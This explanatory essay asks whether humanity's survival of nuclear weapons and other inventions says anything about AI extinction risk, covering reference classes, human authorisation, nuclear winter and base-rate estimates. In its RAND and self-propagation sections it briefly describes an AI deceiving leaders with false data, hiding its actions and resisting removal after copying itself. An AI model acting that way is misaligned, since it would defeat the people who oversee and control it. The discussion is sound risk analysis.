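# Nuclear weapons as a comparison case for AI extinction risk, and whether human authorisation carries over

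## What is being compared, and what does human authorisation mean?

People who try to estimate the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction often start by comparing AI with earlier dangerous inventions, especially nuclear weapons. The United States used two nuclear weapons in war in August 1945. No state has used one in war since, although several have built large arsenals.

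The simplest optimistic reading of this record is that AI is another dangerous invention, and that humanity, having survived the earlier ones, will probably survive this one too. One objection is that the earlier inventions could not act until someone used them. A warhead stays in its silo until people decide to launch it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might act without any such decision. Optimists reply that people must also decide to build an AI system, deploy it and give it power, and that they can refuse at each of those points. The dispute is therefore partly a statistical one, about how much anyone can infer about a new case from a record of survival, and partly about what it means for a machine to need a person's permission.

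### Estimating from similar cases

Suppose a health authority plans a specialist hospital, and its engineers price the steel, labour and equipment at £100 million. They have taken the inside view, which means estimating from the particulars of the case. A colleague could instead take the outside view, which means estimating from the record of similar cases, by checking how far over budget earlier buildings of the same kind ran, without looking at the drawings. Those earlier buildings form the reference class, the set of past cases to which someone assigns the new one in order to estimate how likely an outcome is. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred within the class. For a quantity such as cost, the average overrun is used in the same way.

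British officials have to work this way. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias puts the average past overrun for "non-standard" buildings, which include specialist hospitals, at 51% of capital cost, so the planners should start from £151 million. They may then lower the figure, but only with clear evidence that they have dealt with the usual causes of overrun. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still uses this method. In it, a £100 million infrastructure scheme starts with a 66% addition, or £66 million, and the planners may subtract £30 million from that addition once they have paid for a measure that fully prevents a £30 million risk. They can therefore use the inside view, but only for adjustments they can justify. Anyone who says that human decisions make AI safer than its reference class suggests is asking for a similar adjustment.

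In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls the episode that led him and Amos Tversky to name the inside and outside views. A team writing a school textbook expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams, the expert remembered that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and does not count it as evidence. He claims only that a well-chosen class of comparable cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster adjusts from there.

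Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, set out reference class forecasting for large transport projects. He found that rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average and that forecasters had not improved in seventy years. In his method, the planner picks a class of past projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the spread of outcomes, and places the new project within it. Flyvbjerg advocates the method and thinks it helps most when people attempt something they have not done before, because they are then most optimistic. But he has in mind organisations that are new to a well-known technology. He concedes that the method may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology itself is unfamiliar. Human extinction by AI would be an unprecedented outcome of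 an unfamiliar technology, so both concessions apply in full.

Averages are a poor guide to the worst case even for buildings. The Scottish Parliament building was first estimated to cost £40 million and ended up costing £414 million, according to the trade magazine Building.

### The reference class problem

The hospital is also hard to classify. General hospitals count as standard buildings, for which the Treasury's average overrun is only 24%, but a project that combines a new block on open land with the refurbishment of an old one fits the definitions of both standard and non-standard buildings. The estimate for the same design is £124 million if the planners treat it as standard and £151 million if they treat it as non-standard. If they judge it 70% standard and 30% non-standard by value, they should blend the two rates under the guidance, which gives about £132 million.

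Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different rates, and nothing about the case itself determines which class is the right one. The Victorian logician John Venn noticed the problem, and in the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice is sensible for hospitals, but the narrowest class for something new enough contains only the thing itself, which has no record.

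Treating every probability as conditional helps a little. The chance of a large overrun given that a building is standard does not contradict the chance given that it is non-standard, because they are different quantities, but the planner still has to act on one of them. Saying that probability is only a degree of belief does not avoid the problem either, because a person who wants beliefs to answer to evidence must still decide which evidence counts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can shrink the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A finance ministry can check its categories against many finished projects, while a forecaster of AI extinction has only a single case that lies in the future.

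Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gives an idea of how wide the choice is. He looks for classes that might contain artificial general intelligence (AGI) of superhuman ability, and considers:

- other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological warfare
- the arrival of a species much more intelligent than the rest
- states and corporations, which outmatch any individual
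- earlier inventions
- AI systems already in use
- consumer products with serious defects

The estimates he draws from them lie more than a thousandfold apart.

Critics call what tends to follow "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps putting forward the class it favours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to shut a conversation down. Freitas-Groff replies that the classes should open the conversation, that some are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows what a forecaster is relying on. Someone who dwells on what humans did to other animals will be more worried than someone who dwells on past inventions. The third reply seems the best, and it fits the dispute over nuclear weapons well. The optimist classes AI with past inventions, while the other speaker proposes separating things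 that do nothing until someone uses them from things that can act without a user.

### Which outcome, and which technologies

A base rate also needs a defined outcome, and writers on AI risk use three that are easy to confuse. Extinction means the death of every human. Existential catastrophe also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Freitas-Groff gives permanent disempowerment as an example, where people survive but no longer control their future. Global catastrophe is broader still and means enormous harm across the world, whether or not people recover, though there is no agreed threshold. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe.

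An extinction-level technology is one that serious analysts have argued could kill every human being, whether or not the argument holds. Whether it holds for nuclear weapons matters to the optimist's case, because if they could never have killed everyone, surviving them is weak evidence about a technology that could.

### Four uses of the nuclear comparison

People compare AI with nuclear weapons for different purposes, and evidence that supports one use may not support another. Optimists use the comparison as a base rate. Freitas-Groff thinks AGI perhaps fits most obviously into the class of earlier inventions, but he admits two weaknesses in this approach. Someone has to judge which inventions looked threatening at the time, and because extinction has never happened, the estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's prior assumptions.

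Others use nuclear weapons as proof that a technology can threaten everyone. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), signed by the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The signatories said that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics ...". According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people find the most severe risks hard to raise and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. The mention of nuclear war reminds readers that governments already take some threats to whole societies seriously, but it provides no probability or mechanism. The press release's headline went further and put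 the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that a statement about priorities cannot establish. The pairing with pandemics is also awkward for anyone who wants to carry nuclear authorisation over to AI, because a virus spreads without anyone authorising it.

A third group looks to nuclear weapons for a model of governance. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology because failures in either could be irreversible and global. He recommends outside audits, incident reporting, and export controls for the most sensitive capabilities. He is fairly hopeful about the precedent because, he writes, ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties even though nuclear weapons endangered civilisation as a whole, and other upheavals also became governable in time.

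The same essay also contrasts nuclear weapons with AI. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its developer has released the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Makrehchi concludes that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow. This is in tension with his optimism about governance, because those treaties relied partly on fissile material being scarce enough to control. The speaker who says that earlier inventions could not act until someone used them draws a different contrast, about what happens after a system exists. That contrast would hold even if only one laboratory had the system.

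### Authorisation

Authorisation is a deliberate act by a person entitled to give it, without which the next step should not happen. A technician who knocks a switch with an elbow has not authorised anything, because the act was not deliberate, and neither has a thief who types in a stolen code, because the thief is not entitled to. This definition covers only what should happen, not what does happen if someone or something goes ahead without authorisation.

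An enforced requirement makes a step physically impossible unless the requirement is met. For example, a safe-deposit box may need both the customer's key and the bank's key to open. A requirement by rule works only if people or machines obey it. A firm may demand a manager's signature on every large payment while its software will send the money without one. The difference shows only when someone is dishonest or in a hurry, because on an ordinary day the clerk waits for the signature. Enforcement also comes in degrees, since a lock keeps some people out for some time.

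Nuclear weapons involve both enforcement and rules. A coded lock on a warhead is an attempt at enforcement, while government promises about AI and nuclear launch are, so far, rules. In January 2021 a US commission recommended that key states affirm as policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists commitments to human control from all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and similar statements from India and Pakistan. But it reports no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce the principle. The "can" in the commission's sentence therefore has to mean "may". Such a promise states what a government intends to permit, but whether a machine could launch a weapon depends on how engineers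 have built the system.

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from the same debate. Under a definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop when the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A person on the loop can stop the weapon, but it does not need that person's approval to choose a target or attack. If the operator faints or the radio link fails, only a weapon with a human on the loop carries on. Both phrases leave open whether the arrangement is enforced. An operator may be in the loop only because a manual requires it, with software that would fire without approval, while an operator on the loop may have a switch that reliably cuts the power if reached in time.

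The nuclear vocabulary also obscures the difference between authorising a known effect and authorising the pursuit of a goal. When a president orders a missile launch, the enemy's response and the spread of fires are uncertain, but the warhead makes no choices between the order and the explosion. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Someone who sets one to work authorises a goal and leaves the agent to select the steps, much like granting a power of attorney. That authorisation can be deliberate, given by someone entitled to give it and even enforced by a lock, yet that person may never have considered the particular step that does the harm.

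Both nuclear weapons and AI can involve authorising an agent or authorising something closer to a known effect. A government that lets a commander decide when to fire has authorised a human agent, while approving a program that only sorts X-ray images is much closer to approving a known effect. But the AI systems that worry people most plan and act for themselves. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason to think AGI more damaging than accidental threats such as asteroids. It is also why approval at the start of an agent's task may cover much less of what follows than approval of a launch order.

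## Which technologies could cause human extinction, and which human decisions does each need?

Optimists who list nuclear weapons among the dangers humanity has survived usually assume that the weapons could have killed everyone. In 1983, Paul Ehrlich, Carl Sagan and other biologists and atmospheric scientists wrote in Science that they could not exclude human extinction after a large nuclear war. That possibility is enough to make nuclear weapons an extinction-level technology. It is less clear whether the scientists' argument holds, which depends mostly on the smoke a nuclear war would produce.

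### From detonation to famine

The blast, heat and local fallout of a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people near the targets, and soot from burning cities would endanger the billions who live far away. If enough fires merge into a firestorm, a strong column of hot air carries the soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, absorbing sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. The land then cools, less rain falls, crops fail, and people starve in countries that had no part in the war.

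The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report that the US Congress commissioned, examines each step in this chain. The committee considers the climate physics in the middle fairly well understood. It is much less confident about how weapons would be used and cities would burn at the start, and how people would respond to the shortages at the end. The uncertainty grows along the chain because each step starts from the output of the one before.

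In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues quantified the later links. They used models of the climate, crops and the world's fisheries to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot, each matched to a possible war. They then estimated how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war, once people had eaten the stored food. They measured soot in teragrams, each equal to a million tonnes.

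| War | Weapons | Soot (teragrams) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
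| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 14.8 °C, and calories from the main crops drop by about 90% three to four years later. Even in the smallest war, crop calories fall by 7% over the first five years, which would be the worst shortfall since records began in 1961.

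The totals in the last column depend on what people do, and they reflect only one set of assumptions. Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food, that they give half of their livestock's grain to people, and that each country feeds as many people as it can at a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day while everyone else gets nothing. The model leaves out greenhouses, a switch to hardier crops and emergency foods such as seaweed, all of which might save lives. It also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages and radioactive contamination, which would kill more people.

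Soot in the stratosphere also damages the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimated the effect on skin cancer. They expect up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century after a war that produces 5 teragrams of soot. After a war that produces 150 teragrams, they expect slightly fewer skin cancer deaths than normal, because the soot blocks so much sunlight in the first years. They expect this even though earlier simulations put the later ultraviolet index in the tropics above 35, and 11 already counts as extreme. Their estimates assume that people behave as they did before the war, and leave out deaths from the war and famine. On these figures, skin cancer hardly changes the death toll. The ultraviolet light could do far more harm through its effect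 on crops and animals, which nobody has yet quantified.

The largest war Xia models is also larger than any of the National Academies committee's baseline scenarios. The largest of those has 2,000 warheads because the committee assumes each country would fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest, though it warns that the real number could be much lower or higher. The committee ran no models of its own, excluded fallout and did not link its scenarios to outcomes, so death toll estimates still have to come from studies like Xia's.

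### The dispute over soot

Those studies begin with soot already high in the atmosphere. Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, doubt that most of it would get there. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) simulated the fireballs and fires as well as the climate for the smallest war in the table, which involves one hundred 15-kiloton weapons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 teragrams of soot, close to the 5 that others had assumed. But the vast majority stayed below roughly 12 kilometres, where rain removed it fairly quickly, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

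In the same study, the researchers also simulated placing 5 teragrams of soot directly in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and found effects on temperature and rainfall similar to those in earlier work. So the two groups largely agree about what soot at that height would do, but disagree about how much would get there. A comparison of their work, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), likewise traces their opposite conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow.

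Water vapour may explain part of the gap. When vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that firestorm plumes need this extra heat to reach the heights that matter for climate. They therefore advise against dry simulations and doubt the applicability of the Los Alamos study. Their finding makes that study a good deal less reassuring, but it does not establish that a nuclear winter would follow. Moist plumes also produce rain, which can wash out particles, and the National Academies committee calls this process a major unknown. Modern cities may also burn differently from the wooden ones of 1945.

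The scientists also divide by institution. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian researchers generally warn of severe cooling, while weapons-laboratory scientists play it down. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their judgement, though he grants that neither side is politically neutral. His suspicion may be fair, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. The committee mostly declined to rank the competing studies, and a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war should report in 2027. Until researchers measure or model large urban fires better, it seems right to plan for a serious risk of famine far beyond the warring countries, with a death toll uncertain by billions.

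### Why billions of deaths would not be extinction

If Xia's worst case is right, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people her team assumed would still have food at the end of the second year, though the bombs would have killed some of them. Australia would keep much of its wheat, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both might face large numbers of refugees. The cooling would be worst in the first few years and would ease over about a decade. For humans to go extinct, something would have to kill the people in even the least affected places.

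In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation that has long worked on nuclear strategy, wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They imagined an AI system that could fire all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads, and judged that some people would probably still survive. Humans are too scattered to target, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even detonations over the most fuel-dense places on Earth would throw up less material than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller shock might still kill everybody. But the point about dispersal is strong, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species.

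A small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, according to the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The risk also depends on the size of the arsenals. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* accepts the title's claim for current arsenals, but notes that the world had more than 70,000 weapons at the Cold War peak and could now afford far more.

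Nuclear weapons probably could not have killed everyone, which weakens the simplest argument for optimism. The record since 1945 is better evidence for the narrower claim that governments have so far avoided a war that might have killed billions.

### RAND's search for an AI extinction scenario

The RAND team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The three researchers asked whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction. They did not ask whether an AI system would want to kill everyone, or how likely that was.

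Vermeer and his colleagues were more worried about pathogens than nuclear weapons. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but they thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would still have to find the communities that had cut themselves off and kill them by other means. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and would not rule it out.

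The report did not count ordinary carbon dioxide emissions as an extinction threat, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. This makes it odd evidence about AI, because the danger comes from the gases themselves and a human organisation might also release them.

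Across the three cases, the team concluded that an AI system would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that do the harm, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going once there were no people left to maintain it

They thought the attempt would fail if any one of the four were missing. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

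Every item except perhaps the last involves people. Someone must build the AI system and either connect it to the machinery or fail to keep it out, and others must help it or fail to notice. The Sociable describes one nuclear scenario in which a government deliberately puts AI into its decision chain, and another in which an AI system feeds leaders false data until they decide to strike. In the second, a human still authorises the attack, so requiring human authorisation does not prevent it.

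The first requirement is the most doubtful. People have wiped out many species unintentionally, usually by taking their land or food. RAND's claim that extinction would have to be intentional applies to its three scenarios, which don't include a system taking over the world's farmland for its own purposes. A commenter under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects to the time limit, arguing that once people had permanently lost control, the AI would have no need to hurry and could set some of them against the rest. This is a fair objection to scenarios built around a single attack, but it assumes the loss of control without explaining it. RAND's list is useful for asking how that loss could happen.

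### When one release is enough

Nuclear weapons also differ from several other dangers in that they are not self-propagating. A self-propagating technology can spread or continue after release with no further human act. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb briefly wondered whether its explosion could spread in this way.

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the heat released would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely implausible, and the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. The best-known written version of the argument against it, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946. They compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation.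 If the losses are always greater, the burning dies out. Even assuming a generously high fusion rate, they found that the losses exceeded the gains by a factor of about 1.6 at the least favourable temperature, and other effects added to the margin. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a good experimental basis made further work highly desirable.

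The calculation was correct, but the officials who approved the Trinity test had to rely on it because they could not have intervened after the explosion if it had been wrong.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated part of the fuel as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator later died. The philosopher Toby Ord has compared the yield calculation with the earlier one on atmospheric ignition, as two important thermonuclear calculations, one right and one wrong. An error about a bomb's yield differs from an error about energy losses in air, but it gives some reason to be less confident in a margin of 1.6.

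Bravo was nevertheless a limited mistake. The explosion ended, and the next bomb in the series did not go off until someone decided to fire it. Officials could have stopped the tests after Bravo, but they fired five more bombs that spring.

Pathogens divide in the same way. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak didn't spread beyond the people directly exposed to it. Smallpox spreads more easily between people, so when Janet Parker, a medical photographer, caught it in 1978 in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory, health officials had to trace, vaccinate and isolate her contacts. Parker died and her mother caught the disease, but it spread no further. In 2004 SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, spread to people outside it and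 killed the mother of one of the infected researchers.

People had authorised the research in each of these cases, but nobody authorised the release, which was accidental. An engineered pathogen could escape in the same way, or someone could release it on purpose. Either way, a contagious disease would keep spreading if nobody acted, whereas a missile would stay in its silo.

Mirror life would be harder still to stop. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same forms of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such cells, argued in the journal Science that immune systems might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria. They also argued that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary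 bacteria in check might not control them. Infections could then spread among people, animals and plants. The scientists thought creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and that nobody should do it, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe.

Other scientists repeated the call in February 2025 at a meeting to mark fifty years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium the same year. These are requirements by rule, and a laboratory could ignore them. They are still encouraging, because scientists objected before the thing existed, when refusing to make it could still prevent a release.

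A computer program can be self-propagating too. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers over the early internet. He intended it to spread quietly. Administrators could have blocked it by faking the signal that a copy was already present, so he had it sometimes install itself anyway, but he set the rate far too high. Copies piled up until they slowed or stopped perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet by a rough guess at the time. After Morris realised the program was out of control, a friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Administrators had to clean the machines one by one.

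The worm did not threaten extinction, but it is the closest of these cases to AI. Morris made one decision, to release it, and the program needed no further permission from him. He could not call it back, and his instructions for stopping it had to travel over the network it had jammed. An AI agent that could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there would present the same problem, and it might also respond to attempts to remove it.

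### Repeated decisions, and how people give them up

Chemicals that damage the ozone layer are in between. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and for decades thousands of people decided to make, sell and release them. None of them chose to harm the ozone layer, since the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland only proposed the mechanism in 1974. Because the damage depended on continued production, governments were able to limit it with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They could not remove the chemicals already in the air, and the ozone over Antarctica is expected to recover only in the 2060s.

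Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine is about a hundred times more destructive to ozone than chlorine, atom for atom. If industry had chosen bromine compounds instead, he thought, the world might have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to measure. Producing refrigerants took many human decisions, but these gave little protection while nobody knew the consequences. RAND's scenario involving powerful greenhouse gases would need similarly sustained production, so it depends on an AI system hiding the purpose from the people involved.

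Unlike the other cases, nuclear weapons need a fresh decision for each attack, and the people who make it know they are deciding to destroy something. After Nagasaki, President Truman could halt further atomic bombing because a third bomb would do nothing until someone dropped it. To reach Xia's largest soot scenario, governments would have to launch 4,400 weapons, but one order can launch many missiles, so there would be fewer than 4,400 chances to refuse. Nobody can call a missile back in flight, and the resulting fires would spread without further decisions until they ran out of fuel.

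Suppose, using invented figures, that a hundred laboratories could each release a self-propagating organism, and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so over some period, by choice or by accident. The probability of at least one release is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a catastrophe instead needs two governments each to order an attack, again with an independent 1% chance, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Independence is a bad assumption for nuclear war, where one side's attack makes the other's much more likely, so the real contrast is weaker. Even so, the least careful actor with a self-propagating technology can cause a catastrophe for everyone, while a large nuclear war needs several people to go along with it.

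People can also give up this advantage. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life, with a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn thought such a machine might deter an enemy very well but was still unacceptable, because if deterrence failed it would kill too many people and leave no room for human control. Its builders would have delegated the decision to use it in advance, so nobody would have to decide again before it went off. Nobody is known to have built one, and the Soviet Union's partly automatic Perimeter system, by most accounts, still left the last step to officers. Whether using a weapon requires a fresh human decision therefore depends on how governments organise their weapons as well as on the weapons themselves.

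| Means of harm | Decisions needed before release | Decisions needed after release | Can people recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Build, deploy and order an attack | A new order for each further attack | Not a missile in flight, but unfired weapons stay put |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Build it and switch it on | None; sensors trigger it | Only by disabling it before it fires |
| Ignition of the atmosphere, had it been possible | Fire one bomb | None | No |
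| Contagious engineered pathogen | Create it; release may be an accident | None; people must act to stop it | No, though quarantine and vaccines may contain it |
| Mirror bacteria | Create them; release may be an accident | None | Probably not once established outdoors |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals and powerful greenhouse gases | Many decisions to manufacture and sell or release them | More production for more harm | No, though people can stop adding to them |
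| Morris worm | Write it and release it once | None | No; administrators removed it machine by machine |

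## What risk estimates follow from treating AI as one more dangerous invention?

In 2023 Freitas-Groff estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction if it is judged by humanity's record of surviving nuclear weapons and other dangerous inventions. He did the same for other classes that might contain superhuman AGI. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls these figures priors, meaning starting estimates made before weighing the particular arguments about AI, and he describes the exercise as rough.

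### What each class implies

The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years.

| Class | What he counts | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Species that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that might have looked capable of causing extinction | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
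| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| States and corporations | The share of resources they control | No extinction estimate | None |

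Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species as a reference class, followed by the known extinction threats. He considers the other classes much less informative. For example, none of the curves he fitted to deaths from past AI incidents passed a statistical test. So the class of earlier inventions, which optimists prefer, has little influence on his overall result.

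His risk estimate depends heavily on the kind of average he uses. His weighted arithmetic mean across the classes is about 4%, while his weighted geometric mean is about 0.03%, so two people could agree on every class and weight and still reach estimates that differ more than a hundredfold. One high estimate is enough to keep an arithmetic mean high, whereas a very low estimate pulls a geometric mean down. For example, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 0.0001% is about 0.5%, and the geometric mean is 0.01%.

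Estimates based on species depend heavily on the comparison chosen. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the same extinctions average 6.25% per great ape species. Averaged over some 450 species of primate, the figure is 0.11%. The highest figure seems the most relevant to AGI, because people worry about AGI on the assumption that it would surpass humans, and other primates are poor models for such a system. However, people will design AGI, whereas megafauna had no influence on how humans developed.

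A reader discussing Freitas-Groff's essay suggested that a closer comparison would be the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* spread. They needed much the same food and land as *Homo sapiens*, just as people and AI systems might need the same resources. Freitas-Groff found that *Homo sapiens* may have caused the extinction in perhaps one case in about eighteen, that of the Neanderthals. That would be about 6%, but he thought the evidence too unclear to include.

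States and corporations inform a separate estimate of how much AGI might control. Corporations own more than half of the world's assets, and government spending in the United States is about 44% of the economy. From figures like these and from the other classes, Freitas-Groff estimates AGI's eventual share of the resources people now have at 5% to 60%. He was surprised that this was so much higher than the chance of extinction. People would not necessarily lose control, since they might still decide what AI systems do with those resources.

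### From a list of inventions to a probability

The estimate for inventions needs some mathematics, because nobody can calculate a frequency of extinction from cases in which it never happened. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*, called Beta(0.5, 0.5) or the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they know nothing about a rate. Its density is proportional to

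*p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(−1/2),

so it is highest near 0 and near 1, and its mean is 50%.

The chance of surviving one invention is 1 − *p*. Each survival therefore multiplies the density by 1 − *p*, which shifts weight towards lower values. After *n* survivals the distribution is Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5), and its mean is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Freitas-Groff's three estimates correspond to values of *n* of 81, 9 and about 7. He got the largest count by listing every past invention that he could imagine causing something like extinction, which gives 0.5/82, or 0.61%. He then grouped the list into distinct categories, so that improved versions of older inventions were not counted again, which leaves 9 and gives 5%. For the smallest count, he estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that attract plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which gives 6.3%. All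 three estimates use the same history, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from what he counts as one threatening invention.

He also asks how high *p* could be before humanity's survival became extremely unlikely. If each invention carried a 5.5% risk, the chance of surviving all 81 would be about 1%. With a list of only seven, *p* could be nearly 49% before the chance fell that low. Humanity could therefore have survived a short list of inventions even if each was very dangerous.

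The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. Surviving seven inventions divides the initial 50% by eight. Someone who began at 1%, and held that view just as loosely, would also divide by eight and arrive at 0.125%. The forecaster has to choose the starting estimate, because the record of past inventions determines only the divisor. Freitas-Groff expects his own figure to be too high and suggests treating it as something like an upper bound, because it ignores everything else people know, including that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years.

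Nuclear weapons are a useful check on the inventions formula because they also appear among his known extinction threats. There he uses the Global Challenges Foundation's estimate of a 1 in 2 million chance each year that nuclear war ends human life or causes a collapse with no recovery. Over fifty years that is 0.0025%. The formula gives the next threatening invention a risk roughly 250 to 2,500 times higher. The estimates differ because the foundation's draws on research into what nuclear war would do, while the formula starts from 50% and uses only the evidence that people are still here. The class of inventions is therefore a poor guide even to the risk from nuclear weapons, its most famous example.

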